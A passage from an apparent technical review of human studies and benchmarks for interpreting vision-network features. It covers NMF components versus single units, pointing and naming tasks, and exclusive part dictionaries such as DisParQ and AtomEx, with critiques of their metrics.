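CRAFT clearly beat the heat maps only on the first task, and on the third its users did worse than people given no explanation. The husky task tests whether people can discover a bias in the classifier, and a recognisable component for the background can help with that as much as one for ears or muzzles. The study is therefore evidence that CRAFT is useful in some settings, but not that its components are parts.

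### NMF components against single units

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, tested both kinds of representation with the same two-choice task. They recruited 481 people for three experiments, which 133, 130 and 129 people respectively completed while also passing the attention checks. (These and later figures are from the paper's March 2026 revision.) Each participant completed 40 trials, which showed either only units or only components.

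The researchers took 80 units from layers throughout ResNet50 and another 80 from VGG16. They then found a matching component for each unit:

1. Take the 300 images that activate the unit most.
2. Use CRAFT to factorize the layer's activations for these images into ten components.
3. Keep the component that is most often the strongest of the ten across the 300 images.
4. Rank 2,900 images by this component (the 2,500 that activate the unit most and the 400 that activate it least), and draw the trial's images from the two ends.

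The third step was meant to make the comparison between components and units fair. A component picked at random might describe only noise, and picking the one with the most influence on the network's output would give components an advantage, since the units had not been picked that way.

The choice still affects what the comparison means. Suppose a unit is active on cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and cats are more common among its top 300 images. The selected component might then cover only the cats. Participants would find it easier to recognise than the unit, but a full account of the unit would also need the component for cars. Colin and colleagues did not test the other nine components, and they leave dictionaries fitted to a whole layer's activations for future research. Their experiments show that the most common pattern within a unit's top images is easier to recognise than the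 unit itself, but not that people would recognise most of the components in a complete list.

Colin and colleagues kept the original form of the task in Experiment I, but they noticed a flaw in it that they call a semantic confound. If a unit's top images show various animals and its weakest images all show monkeys, a participant can reject the photograph of a monkey without knowing what the unit responds to. For Experiment II, they looked for weakly activating images with the same category labels as the strongly activating set. Where they found too few, they used broader categories, in up to four rounds. This worked for all but one unit, which they excluded. They applied the same control to VGG16 in Experiment III.

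| Experiment | Network | NMF components | Single units |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: original task | ResNet50 | 83.5 ± 1.4% | 78.8 ± 1.5% |
| II: category control | ResNet50 | 85.1 ± 1.4% | 76.2 ± 1.6% |
| III: category control | VGG16 | 81.5 ± 1.5% | 77.1 ± 1.6% |

The margins are 95% confidence intervals, and all three differences are statistically significant. The result for units in Experiment I is fairly close to the 83% that Zimmermann and colleagues found for ResNet50 with a slightly different selection.

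If participants either recognise the pattern or guess with a 50% chance of being right, they recognise it in a fraction 2*a* − 1 of trials, where *a* is their accuracy. In Experiment II, this fraction is 70% for components and 52% for units. For VGG16, it is 63% for components and 54% for units. By this estimate, people recognise components more often, but they already recognise units in about half of trials.

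With the control, the gap grew from 4.7 to 8.9 percentage points. It should have shrunk if the category shortcut had caused the advantage in Experiment I. However, after looking through the trials, Colin and colleagues judged that the control had only partly succeeded, because matching images on a broad category can still leave dogs on one side of the screen and horses on the other.

In the simulated two-choice task in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, k-means directions kept their advantage over single neurons in the brain at every level of difficulty. The experiments with people used only images near the extremes, so it is unknown whether NMF components would keep their advantage in the harder versions.

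### Depth and axis alignment

In both networks, people recognised components more accurately when they came from deeper layers. The correlation between accuracy and depth was 0.35 for ResNet50 and 0.38 for VGG16. For units, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.24, neither significant after correction for multiple tests. Colin and colleagues conclude that the advantage of components increases with depth. This would encourage anyone looking for parts, since early layers mostly respond to colours and textures.

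The evidence for this increase is weaker than it looks, because a significant correlation and a non-significant one may not differ significantly. A rough test of the difference, which treats the units and components as independent samples, gives p = 0.09 for ResNet50 and p = 0.34 for VGG16. Components are easier to recognise in deep layers, but it is less certain that units show no such improvement.

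Colin and colleagues also measured each component's axis alignment by applying Hoyer's index to its weights. The average was 0.40 for ResNet50 and 0.45 for VGG16, where 1 means that a component uses a single unit. In a layer of 512 units, a component would have an index of 0.45 if it used 166 units equally, and 0.40 if it used 195. The components are therefore distributed codes by any ordinary definition, and people recognised them more often than they recognised single units, so a representation does not have to be local for people to interpret it.

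The researchers interpret ResNet50's lower alignment as a sign of greater superposition. That is possible, but low alignment can also occur without superposition. Ten components fitted to 300 images can't show how many features the layer contains. The two networks' layers also differ in width, which affects the index.

ResNet50 was significantly easier to interpret than VGG16 when components were used (85.1% against 81.5%), but not when single units were used (76.2% against 77.1%). A ranking of networks based on single units may therefore partly reflect how well each network's features happen to line up with its units.

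### Recognising a tram is not recognising a part

In one of the paper's sample trials, the correct answer is a photograph of a yellow tram. A participant could pick it because the reference images also show trams, contain a lot of yellow or have similar windows, and the choice would count as correct in each case. The task measures whether a set of images shares a recognisable pattern, which may be a whole object, a colour or a scene.

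The trials also contain no heat maps, so participants see whole images without being shown where the component is active. In an example from Zimmermann and colleagues, the top images for a unit that responds to feathers would probably all show birds. A participant who thought the unit detects birds, beaks or blue sky would often choose correctly, and the experimenter wouldn't know about the mistake.

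The way researchers rank images favours large patterns too. Zimmermann and colleagues define a unit's activation for an image as the average over its feature map. Suppose a unit responds to snouts, with an activation of 10 in each cell the snout fills and 0 elsewhere. On a 14 × 14 grid, a snout that fills 4 cells gives an average of 40/196 = 0.2, while a close-up where it fills 60 cells gives 3.1. The unit's top images will therefore tend to be close-ups.

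The two-choice task mainly tests one of the four conditions for reading a representation as parts, which is that each component has one meaning. It partly tests recurrence, since the pattern has to appear in new images. It does not test spatial confinement or require participants to combine components into a description of an object. High accuracy is good evidence that people can interpret a component but very weak evidence that the component is a part.

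### Answering by elimination

In May 2026, four of the same researchers published a stronger criticism of the task in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026). They kept the weakly activating reference images but replaced the strongly activating ones with images from the middle of the unit's range (rank 25,000 out of 50,000), which carry almost no information about what the unit responds to. If the task measured only understanding of the unit, accuracy should have fallen to 50%.

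Accuracy was 60.0% for units of ResNet-50, in 2,480 trials with 62 people, and 53.6% for units of a vision transformer, ViT-B/32, in 1,840 trials with 46 people. Both are significantly above chance. Participants could apparently still work out what a unit did not respond to, such as corn, and choose the other photograph.

The size of this effect depends on the network, which makes comparisons between networks unreliable. Zimmermann and colleagues had found accuracies of 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. ResNet-50 is 23 points above its new baseline and ViT-B/32 is about 26 points above its own, so the order reverses. Subtracting the baselines is a crude correction, since people who understand a unit don't need to eliminate anything, but it shows that a three-point difference between networks means little.

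The finding also affects the comparison of units and components, because that comparison used the same format and nobody measured a baseline for the components. Elimination could explain the components' advantage only if it helped more with components than with units. The advantage grew under the category control, which should have made elimination harder, so elimination is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The gap's exact size is still uncertain.

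### Pointing and naming

Colin and colleagues replaced the two-choice task with two new ones to avoid the problem. They studied six vision transformers: two trained with category labels (ViT-S and ViT-B), two trained on images alone (DINOv2 and DINOv3), and two trained on images with text (CLIP and SigLIP). For each, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the patch tokens of a late layer, with ten times as many components as units. They then chose 559 photographs from different categories. After removing components that were active on more than 10% of all patches, they tested the three that mattered most to each photograph's classification.

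Participants saw nine photographs that strongly activate the component, a heat map for each, and a synthetic image. The heat maps came from RISE, a method that covers random areas of a photograph and records how the activation changes. In the pointing task, participants then clicked where they expected the component to be active in a new photograph. In the naming task, they described the component in a short phrase and rated their confidence. The analysis includes about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

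The pointing score depends on how the clicked pixel ranks among all pixels of the new photograph's heat map. Let p be the share of pixels with a value no higher than that of the clicked one, and p̄ the same share for the map's average value. The score is

0.5 · p / p̄ if p < p̄, and 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − p̄) / (1 − p̄) otherwise.

Suppose the share of pixels with below-average values, p̄, is 70%. A click on a pixel that ranks above 97% of the others scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.27/0.3 = 0.95, and a click on one that ranks above 35% scores 0.25. A click on a pixel of average value scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues describe as chance. But random clicks would average 0.75 − 0.5p̄, which is 0.40 in this example and lower for more concentrated maps. The formula therefore doesn't automatically favour components that are active in a small area.

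The researchers scored names for plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is how similar a description is to small crops around the peaks of the heat maps, as measured by a CLIP model. Descriptions of unrelated components have a plausibility of 0.19. Agreement is how similar different people's descriptions of the same component are. The table gives each network's median scores for pointing (out of 100) and naming, and average confidence on a scale from 1 to 5.

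| Network | Trained on | Pointing | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images and text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images and text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

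ViT-B scored higher than the four networks of similar size on both tasks. Networks that classified more accurately did not tend to score higher for interpretability. People felt most confident about DINOv2, although it came last in pointing and agreement, so confidence is a poor measure of whether they understand a component.

These tasks are closer to a test for parts because participants see where each component is active, but participants can still score well without recognising the part. Someone who believes that a component stands for "dog" can click on the middle of the dog and score well if the component is active there. The study has no baseline for people who click on the main object without having seen the explanation. The naming score also rewards naming the whole object. In an example with a component for a stingray's eyes, "stingray's bulging eyes" scored 0.29 against the crops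 and "stingray" scored 0.26, far above the 0.19 for unrelated descriptions.

### Spatial locality

Colin and colleagues then looked for network properties that correlate with higher scores. They measured spatial locality by applying Hoyer's index to the heat maps and averaging over each network's components. Across the six networks, spatial locality had a rank correlation of 0.91 with pointing, 0.99 with the plausibility of names and 0.82 with agreement. People could locate and name components more accurately in networks whose components were active in smaller areas. If this result holds up, it is a reason to expect parts-based representations to be easier to interpret, since their components are spatially confined.

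With six networks, though, the estimates are very imprecise. Treating 0.91 as an ordinary correlation gives a 95% interval from about 0.4 to 0.99. The researchers also tested around ten other properties against the same three scores, so a few strong correlations could arise by chance. One of these properties, agreement with people's judgements of which broad kinds of object are alike, correlated at about 0.85 with all three scores on one dataset. Six networks are too few to separate its effect from that of locality.

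Hoyer's index ignores whether active pixels are adjacent, so Colin and colleagues also measured how well each heat map compresses as an image file. Compact patches compress better than scattered dots. The correlations with this measure were in the expected direction, but only the one with agreement was significant.

The measurements are also not independent, because the researchers used the same heat maps to calculate the locality index, give participants hints, score their clicks and make the crops for judging names. A concentrated heat map gives a clearer hint, whatever the component stands for. When the researchers rescored the clicks with heat maps from a different method, ViT-B still came first and SigLIP last, but the rank correlation between the two sets of network scores was only 0.71.

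An earlier study by Zimmermann and colleagues seems to conflict with this result. It found almost no relationship between how concentrated a unit's feature maps were and how easy the unit was to interpret, with correlations between −0.24 and 0.14. However, its participants saw no heat maps, so a concentrated activation couldn't help them. The study also compared units within each network, whereas the 2026 correlations compare whole networks. One network's components could be more local and more recognisable on average than another's, even if the local components within each network were no easier to recognise than the rest. To find out whether locality itself helps, researchers would have to compare components of the same network, or change a network's locality without changing anything else. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, scored well above DINOv2 in pointing, but the two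 also differ in other ways.

Largely the same people produced this study and the comparison of NMF with units. Colin, Goetschalckx, Serre and Oliver co-wrote both. Fel co-wrote the earlier comparison, and Colin, Serre and Fel also helped develop CRAFT. This overlap is no reason to doubt the data, and the group published the evidence against its own earlier task. But no other group appears to have repeated either main result with human participants.

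### Asking people about parts

Two studies from late 2026 are more direct. Pardyl and colleagues ran a user study on whether their components are consistent across images. In *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models*, Benou and Riklin Raviv (2026) asked 32 people whether a highlighted region was a valid part of a named concept.

The method trains one sparse autoencoder on patch tokens and another on the description of the whole image. It then learns a table of non-negative links that predict each image-level component from a few local ones. For each link, participants saw the name of the image-level component and three photographs with heat maps of the local one, and answered yes or no. They answered yes more often for learned links than for links based only on how often two components occur together, and their answers varied less from link to link.

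This is the right question to ask about parts, but the test was small, with ten links per method. The researchers drew these links from the quarter of image-level components that were most specific to a category. Participants already knew the name of the whole, so they had to accept or reject a part rather than recognise one. "Part" also had a broad meaning, since the method is also meant to link "street" to cars and pedestrians.

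The same participants compared two methods of naming local components. CLIP-Dissect ignores where a component is active, while a version by Benou and Riklin Raviv matches words to the active locations. The test used 15 components on which the two methods disagreed. For each one, participants saw the heat maps and could choose either method's label, a random label or none. They chose the location-based labels more often.

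## Overlapping dictionaries compared with one part per location

The people in these studies looked at one component at a time. To interpret a whole image, a person also has to account for the other components active in the same place. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) allows several components to be active at each location. Some newer methods allow exactly one, which divides the image into regions that don't overlap.

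### The case for each

Suppose objects vary across ten kinds of part, ten colours and ten textures. An overlapping dictionary can describe every combination with 30 components, because a cell over a shiny red door activates "door", "red" and "shiny" together. With only one component per cell, a dictionary would need 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 components to distinguish every combination.

Overlap also helps with mixed cells. In the earlier example, a cell with unit values (4, 3, 3) was the sum of twice "leg" (2, 1, 0) and once "grass" (0, 1, 3). An exclusive method can assign the cell to only one component. If it picks the nearest, the cell becomes "leg", because the squared distance is 17 to leg and 20 to grass. The difference between the cell and "leg", (2, 2, 3), is then lost unless the method stores it separately.

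The case for exclusive assignment is that people can read the result at a glance. Each location has one label, the areas add up to 100%, and a person doesn't have to work out which of several active components represents the part and which represents the colour. Exclusive regions also suit rules based on area, because the same patch of a bus can't count twice.

Exclusive assignment, the constraint used in k-means, gave the largest reconstruction error of the three constraints that Fel, Boutin and colleagues compared. An exclusive method therefore needs another way to keep the information that the map leaves out.

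### How DisParQ divides an image

DisParQ, which Pardyl and colleagues released in October 2026, keeps that information in a separate code. It reads the patch tokens of a network that stays fixed, usually DINOv2, and learns without category names, part outlines or text. It processes an image as follows:

1. Combine the patch tokens from the network's last four layers and enlarge the 16 × 16 grid to 32 × 32, using the photograph as a guide.
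2. Compare each cell with the 1,024 components in the dictionary. In a cell with features a, component dₙ gets the share exp(−‖a − dₙ‖²) / Σₘ exp(−‖a − dₘ‖²).
3. Average each component's share over all cells and keep the 16 components with the highest averages, after a correction that stops a few components from dominating every image.
4. Assign each cell to the nearest of these 16.
5. For each component, average the features of its region, scale this average and the component to length one, and subtract the component. Store the difference as a code of 16 numbers, each with 64 possible values. This code is the component's "attribute".
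6. Pass the map, the components and their attributes to a small transformer, which predicts the original network's description of the whole image.

Training makes the prediction in step 6 match the original description. Several penalties also shape the regions. One favours assigning neighbouring cells with similar features to the same component, and another requires the map to turn and shift with the photograph.

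The predicted descriptions lose very little information. A simple classifier labelled 83.2% of ImageNet photographs correctly using them, compared with 83.4% using DINOv2's own descriptions.

However, a person can't read all of that information. The choice of 16 components from 1,024 takes 16 × 10 = 160 bits, the map takes 1,024 × 4 = 4,096 bits, and the attributes take 16 × 16 × 6 = 1,536 bits. The attributes therefore hold almost ten times as much information as the list of components, but a person can't interpret their code without examples. The attributes record differences such as whether the head of a four-legged animal belongs to a tiger, a leopard or a domestic cat. Removing them in a test on PartImageNet lowered accuracy by 12.2 percentage points.

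The separation between part and appearance is also incomplete. When Pardyl and colleagues described regions by their attributes alone, the nearest match had the same part label 78.9% of the time, compared with 79.7% when they used the components. Matches further down the list had the same label much less often.

### Scores on PartImageNet

The main comparison uses PartImageNet's part outlines. Pardyl and colleagues trained several SAEs on the same DINOv2 tokens, including TopK SAE and PatchSAE. They also tested CFM, a published SAE for a different network, and two methods that come close to giving each location one component, PIP-Net and ProtoQuant. ProtoQuant matches each patch to an entry in a learned list, much as k-means does.

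The adjusted Rand index (ARI) and normalized mutual information (NMI) in the table are the relabelled versions, which don't penalise splitting. "ARI within images" is computed separately for each image and then averaged. Locality is the best IoU between a part and any component active in the same image. Consistency is the IoU between a part and one component fixed for that part, averaged over all images that contain the part or the component. All values are percentages.

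| Method | Components per location | ARI | NMI | ARI within images | Locality | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DisParQ | One | 62.3 | 69.8 | 26.3 | 36.4 | 16.3 |
| ProtoQuant | Roughly one | 56.3 | 68.7 | 28.4 | 18.1 | 7.3 |
| PIP-Net | Roughly one | 34.3 | 54.2 | 19.1 | 30.5 | 10.2 |
| TopK SAE | Several | 36.0 | 58.0 | 16.1 | 20.6 | 9.8 |
| PatchSAE | Several | 34.9 | 60.1 | 17.0 | 24.7 | 4.4 |
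| CFM | Several | 24.5 | 51.4 | 12.5 | 22.9 | 12.4 |
| PCA for each category | One | 34.4 | 53.4 | 12.2 | 22.9 | 4.3 |

(PIP-Net and ProtoQuant appear here in the versions that don't use category labels.)

DisParQ beats the best SAE by 26.3 points on ARI and 9.7 on NMI. ProtoQuant also beats every SAE on both, but its consistency is lower than that of TopK SAE and CFM. Assigning one component to each location therefore doesn't guarantee that the same component will mark the same part in other images. Even DisParQ's consistency is low in absolute terms, because the best single component for a typical part has an average IoU of about a sixth.

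The comparison includes PCA but no form of NMF. In the PCA row, each category has its own 16 components, and each patch goes to the component with the largest projection, positive or negative. This baseline has an unfair advantage because it uses the true category of each test image to choose the components, yet it only matches the SAEs. Computing separate PCA components for each image, which don't recur across images, gave an ARI of 0.2. Semi-NMF with one dictionary for all images would be a more informative baseline.

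### How far the scores favour exclusive maps

ARI and NMI need one label for each cell, so scoring an SAE with them means keeping only the strongest of each cell's active components. Suppose some photographs contain equal numbers of cells over black wheels, silver wheels, black bumpers and silver bumpers. In each cell, an SAE might activate "wheel" or "bumper" with strength 2 and "black" or "silver" with strength 3. A person could label every cell correctly from the two part components. But the strongest component is always the colour, which is unrelated to the part, so both scores would be about zero.

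Locality and consistency don't have this problem, because they compare each component's own region with the part and let regions overlap. DisParQ also leads on both, which is better evidence for it than the larger gap in ARI. However, the comparison allowed only 16 components per image. With 64, TopK SAE's consistency rose from 9.5 to 13.6 (for a dictionary of 1,024 components), and CFM's locality rose from 22.9 to 38.8, above DisParQ's 36.4. Some of the gain in locality is probably luck, since having more components makes it more likely that one will match a part by chance. Still, a limit of 16 favours a method that needs one component per region over one that also uses components for colours and textures.

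A different problem affects every method in the table. PartImageNet has separate labels for the heads of different kinds of animal, so a method can raise its ARI and NMI by recognising the kind of object without dividing it into parts. Suppose there are 12 kinds of object with three parts each, all equally large. A labelling that gives each kind of object a single label and ignores parts would have an NMI of

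2 × log₂ 12 / (log₂ 36 + log₂ 12) = 0.82

and an ARI of 0.48. The real parts differ in size, so these exact values don't apply, but they are high enough that an ARI of 36 or even 62 is hard to interpret without such a baseline. Pardyl and colleagues calculated one for their retrieval test, but not for ARI or NMI.

This problem affects the ARI within images less, because most photographs show one kind of object. DisParQ's score falls from 62.3 to 26.3 on this version, which puts it slightly behind ProtoQuant. Splitting may explain some of the drop, since this version doesn't relabel components first. DisParQ still scores well above the best SAE's 17.0, so its advantage over SAEs doesn't come only from recognising categories.

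The size of the gap also depends on the network. The next table compares DisParQ with TopK SAE on six networks, with 1,024 components for both. (The values come from the differences that Pardyl and colleagues report.)

| Network | ARI: DisParQ | ARI: TopK SAE | NMI: DisParQ | NMI: TopK SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 62.3 | 31.3 | 69.8 | 55.5 |
| DINOv3 | 57.4 | 51.9 | 65.6 | 66.2 |
| TIPSv2 | 48.6 | 41.2 | 60.4 | 60.7 |
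| CLIP | 44.5 | 30.7 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| SigLIP 2 | 36.4 | 10.3 | 53.0 | 38.1 |
| CLIP-DINOiser | 45.3 | 46.9 | 62.2 | 63.1 |

DisParQ leads the SAE in ARI by 31 points on DINOv2 and by 5.5 points on DINOv3, but the SAE scores slightly higher on CLIP-DINOiser. The need for one label per cell applies to every network, so it can't explain this variation by itself. The strongest component at a location may be a part more often in some networks than in others. The gap on DINOv2 isn't a general measure of how much better exclusive dictionaries are, though DisParQ does keep a clear lead in locality on all six networks.

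Besides exclusivity, DisParQ differs from the SAEs in having a penalty that favours smooth regions. When Pardyl and colleagues removed this penalty, accuracy hardly changed, but consistency fell by 7.9 points and the average IoU with matched parts fell by 6.9. Removing a different penalty, which pushes each cell towards one confident choice, raised consistency by 1.3 points and IoU by 1.7. No experiment let components overlap while keeping the rest of the method the same, so it is unclear how much of DisParQ's advantage comes from exclusivity.

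### The study with 120 people

The user study tested more directly whether people understand the components. Each of 120 participants answered 42 questions about components from DisParQ, PIP-Net and CFM. In half of the questions, participants saw image patches that strongly activate a component and chose which of four marked regions in a new photograph corresponds to that component. They could also answer "none of the above", so guessing would be correct at most 25% of the time.

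| | All | Birds (CUB) | Cars | PartImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DisParQ | 69.1% | 65.0% | 72.9% | 69.3% |
| PIP-Net | 60.1% | 63.6% | 63.6% | 53.2% |
| CFM | 51.5% | 50.0% | 56.7% | 48.6% |

DisParQ's lead over PIP-Net was significant overall but not for birds. In the other half of the questions, participants rated how clearly all the patches showed the same visual feature. DisParQ had the highest average rating, but on PartImageNet all three methods got similarly low ratings.

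This task requires people to locate a component, which makes it a better test of parts than the original two-choice task. But the correct answer was the region that the method had assigned to the component, so a participant could answer correctly even if the component marked half of a door and some road. CFM was the only overlapping dictionary in the study, and it was built for a different network than DisParQ, so its lower score may come from the network rather than the overlap. Regions from an overlapping dictionary can also cover one another, which could make the four choices hard to tell apart even if each component has a clear meaning.

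### AtomEx and the beagle's head

AtomEx, which Tredowicz and colleagues released in November 2026, also gives each location one component, but it learns a separate set of components for each category. The aim is to explain why a fixed vision transformer does or doesn't label a photograph "beagle", for example. The components and the scoring rule come from these steps:

1. Run the network on 16 slightly shifted copies of each photograph and interleave the patch tokens, which turns the 14 × 14 grid into a 56 × 56 grid.
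2. Assign each cell to the nearest of 20 components, measured by the angle between their directions. Ten components can count as evidence and ten serve as a place to discard everything else.
3. Train a small network to reproduce the original network's yes-or-no decision from the maps of the ten evidence components alone. The components are adjusted at the same time, with a penalty on the length of their borders.
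4. Fix the components and replace the small network with the points rule described earlier.

The discard components matter for the border penalty because, without them, every cell would have to belong to an evidence component, and the easiest way to shorten the borders would be to let one component fill the image. When the discard components can hold the background, the evidence components can shrink. On the three main categories, the penalty reduced the evidence components' average area from 52% to 20% of the image, while agreement with the original network stayed at about 99%.

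This penalty had little effect on the match with annotated parts, unlike the penalty on neighbouring cells in DisParQ. Tredowicz and colleagues used PartImageNet++, which has part outlines for ImageNet photographs, and calculated NMI over 100 photographs per category. For comparison, they shifted the part masks to random positions, and they paired each component map with the parts of another photograph.

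| | Beagle | School bus |
|---|---|---|
| NMI with border penalty | 0.116 | 0.096 |
| NMI without border penalty | 0.109 | 0.092 |
| Part masks shifted | 0.007 | 0.008 |
| Parts from another photograph | 0.007 | 0.009 |

The agreement is 12 to 17 times the chance baseline, and the last row shows that this isn't merely because components and parts tend to lie in the same area of a photograph. On photographs not used for fitting, NMI was 0.105 for both categories. The baseline was higher (0.018 and 0.020) because there were fewer photographs, so the agreement was only five or six times the baseline.

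Agreement can be many times the chance level and still be weak. Beagles have four annotated parts (head, body, tail and paw). If these were equally large and 20 components divided each part into five equal pieces, NMI would be 0.63. The actual value is 0.116, so splitting alone can't explain why it is so low. One reason is that the components that count in favour of "beagle" cover only 37% to 48% of each part, and other components cover the rest.

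Several of those components often cover the same part. Three of the five lie mostly on the head, and one of these marks the ears. Tredowicz and colleagues measured this sharing with the exponential of the entropy, which is 3 when three components cover equal areas of a part and 1 when a single component covers all of it. The beagle's head scored 2.9, and its tail had no component of its own. The school bus's wheels scored 1.0. An exclusive map can therefore give one component to each location and still have several components for one named part, though this finer division isn't a failure of interpretation.

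### Learning parts from category labels

PDiscoFormer (2024) learns parts from category labels. It assigns each DINOv2 patch to one of a small number of parts or to the background, averages the features within each part, and classifies the image from these averages. Penalties keep the parts compact and different from one another.

On PartImageNet, Pardyl and colleagues measured an ARI of 37.9 for a version of PDiscoFormer with 50 parts, well below DisParQ, and a consistency of only 2.0. PDiscoFormer did better on birds. When they used the positions of the parts to predict points such as the beak, the average error was 2.9% of the image size for PDiscoFormer with 16 parts and 9.4% for DisParQ, compared with 15.5% for always predicting the average position. PDiscoFormer had an advantage in this test because it used larger images and has a separate component for background. Birds also share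 one body plan, so a few parts can describe every species, while PartImageNet mixes snakes, cars and bottles.

Tredowicz and colleagues ran PDiscoFormer on their school-bus photographs. With eight parts, its NMI was 0.088, close to AtomEx's 0.096. With 25 parts it rose to 0.171, but the parts then filled 61% of the image and included the houses behind the bus. They also point out that PDiscoFormer's classifier uses the features inside each part, so a part's shape needn't carry any evidence for the category, whereas the small network in AtomEx gets only the maps.

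### SAEs compared with annotations and captions

Overlapping dictionaries need tests that don't reduce each location to its strongest component. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) compares components with attributes, such as a striped belly, that people have marked as present or absent in whole images. An attribute may match several components, because SAEs often split one concept into pieces.

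To find the best group, they repeatedly add the component that best matches the images not yet explained, and stop when the overall match no longer improves. They measure the match with the F₁ score,

F₁ = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN),

where TP counts images with both the attribute and an active component, FP those with only the component, and FN those with only the attribute. Suppose images 1 to 4 show a striped belly. A component active on images 1 and 2 has an F₁ of 4/6 = 0.67, and one active on images 3, 4 and 5 has an F₁ of 4/7 = 0.57. Together they cover all four images with one false alarm, which gives 8/9 = 0.89.

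Larger dictionaries have more components to choose from, so they get better matches by chance. Klotz and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the score of an SAE of the same size with random weights. Comparing against a random SAE is also a useful check on other measures, because in their tests existing measures didn't reliably distinguish trained SAEs from untrained ones.

A component can also match an attribute only because it responds to something that often appears with it, such as a background where striped birds are common. To test for this, Klotz and colleagues made pairs of synthetic images that differ in one attribute or object, and checked whether the matched components switched on when it was added and off when it was removed. For SAEs on both CLIP and DINOv2, larger dictionaries tended to match the annotations better but respond less reliably to these changes, so the researchers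 recommend dictionaries of moderate size. Enlarging DisParQ's dictionary involved a similar trade-off.

Annotations of whole images don't reveal where a component is active, so this test can't distinguish a component for the striped belly from one for the whole bird. Chiaburu and colleagues use positions in a different test, which relies on language models:

1. Divide each image into a grid and have a captioning model describe every patch.
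2. Give a language model the captions and a component's activations for five images, and ask it what the component responds to.
3. Give a language model this explanation and the captions of ten other images, five of which strongly activate the component, and ask it to predict the activation of every patch.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

A component for snouts should score well here only if its explanation predicts which patches activate it, so an explanation that names the whole dog would score lower. But the score also depends on whether the captioning model identifies snouts correctly, and Chiaburu and colleagues note that patch size strongly affects the explanations. A low score may therefore reflect a poor caption rather than a meaningless component.

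They checked the method in a user study and compared its score with common measures of SAE quality, including reconstruction error, sparsity and how similar the components are. These measures correlated neither with the new score nor with each other. Existing measures also failed to detect untrained SAEs, so error and sparsity alone are not a good basis for inferring that an SAE is interpretable.

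### Different dictionaries from different training runs

An SAE can pass any of these tests in one training run and learn different components in the next. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues found that SAEs of the same design, trained on similar data, could learn very different dictionaries. They measured this by pairing the most similar components from two runs and averaging how closely their directions agreed. NMF has a similar problem, because many cones can fit the same data, but an SAE has many more components and so more ways to arrange them.

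Their remedy is to require each component to be a weighted average of real activations:

d = Σᵢ wᵢaᵢ, with wᵢ ≥ 0 and Σᵢ wᵢ = 1,

where aᵢ is a row of the activation matrix written as a column. Suppose the data consist of the points (4, 0) and (0, 4). A component can then be (1, 3), which is a quarter of the first point and three quarters of the second, but it can't be (5, −1). An ordinary SAE may place components in such empty regions, where the data do little to hold them in position. A relaxed version of the method lets each component move a short distance away from its weighted average.

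The stricter form of convex NMF uses this same constraint. Fel, Lubana and colleagues found that convex NMF and semi-NMF, both older methods, were more stable than ordinary SAEs but gave a worse balance between sparsity and reconstruction error. The relaxed archetypal SAE was much more stable than ordinary SAEs and reconstructed activations about as well. Like convex NMF, however, it can barely separate parts that always occur together.

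Exclusive methods also need stability checks. Tredowicz and colleagues trained AtomEx three times for each category and compared the areas covered by components that count as positive evidence. The IoU between runs averaged 0.75 for school buses and 0.55 for beagles, compared with about 0.17 when the maps came from different photographs. AtomEx also divided school buses into roof, windows, lower body and wheels in nearly the same way each time. For beagles, the muzzle component from one run had no counterpart in another, although both runs matched the original network's decisions more than 99% of the time.

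## Whether the network uses the parts it appears to contain

AtomEx matched the network's decisions almost perfectly with two different ways of dividing a beagle into parts, so a close match doesn't by itself show which parts the network relies on. Tredowicz and colleagues acknowledge this. They don't claim to have recovered the causes of the network's decisions, even though their points rules agreed with it 98.4% of the time over twenty categories.

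The statement that a network "uses heads" combines three claims:

- Location: a component is active where the head is.
- Cause: the head's pixels make the component active.
- Reliance: the network's decision depends on the component.

IoU and the other overlap scores measure only where a component is active. Suppose a component is active only over gulls' heads, with a strength of 10, in photographs that all show gulls at sea. Its IoU with the annotated heads is nearly perfect, so a researcher names it "head". When the researcher paints a head grey, the activation at that position falls only to 9. When the researcher restores the head and replaces the water with grass, it falls to 1. The water causes most of the activation, although the component is never active on the water. When the researcher sets the component to zero, the score for "gull" stays the same because the network computes it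 from other components.

In this example, the claim about location is true, but the claims about cause and reliance are false. If the score had fallen in the last step, the claim about reliance would have been true, but the network would have been using the component as a sign of water, not of a head.

### How the rest of the image gets into a cell

Most of the image can affect a cell in the last VGG block, but pixels near the middle of the cell's window reach it by more routes. With two stacked 3 × 3 filters, for example, the central pixel contributes through nine routes and a corner pixel through one. A cell therefore tends to reflect the image content at its own position most, but the design doesn't guarantee this.

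Transformers don't have such a window, because self-attention lets every token draw on the whole image. In *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this information comes from other parts of the same object. They divided birds into parts, averaged the tokens within each part, and trained simple classifiers to predict attributes such as bill shape or wing colour from each average. Part specificity is the mean AP for predicting a part's attributes from its own tokens, minus the mean AP for predicting them from the other parts' tokens. If head tokens predict head attributes with an AP of 0.60 and the other parts' tokens predict them with an AP of 0.58, the specificity is 0.02.

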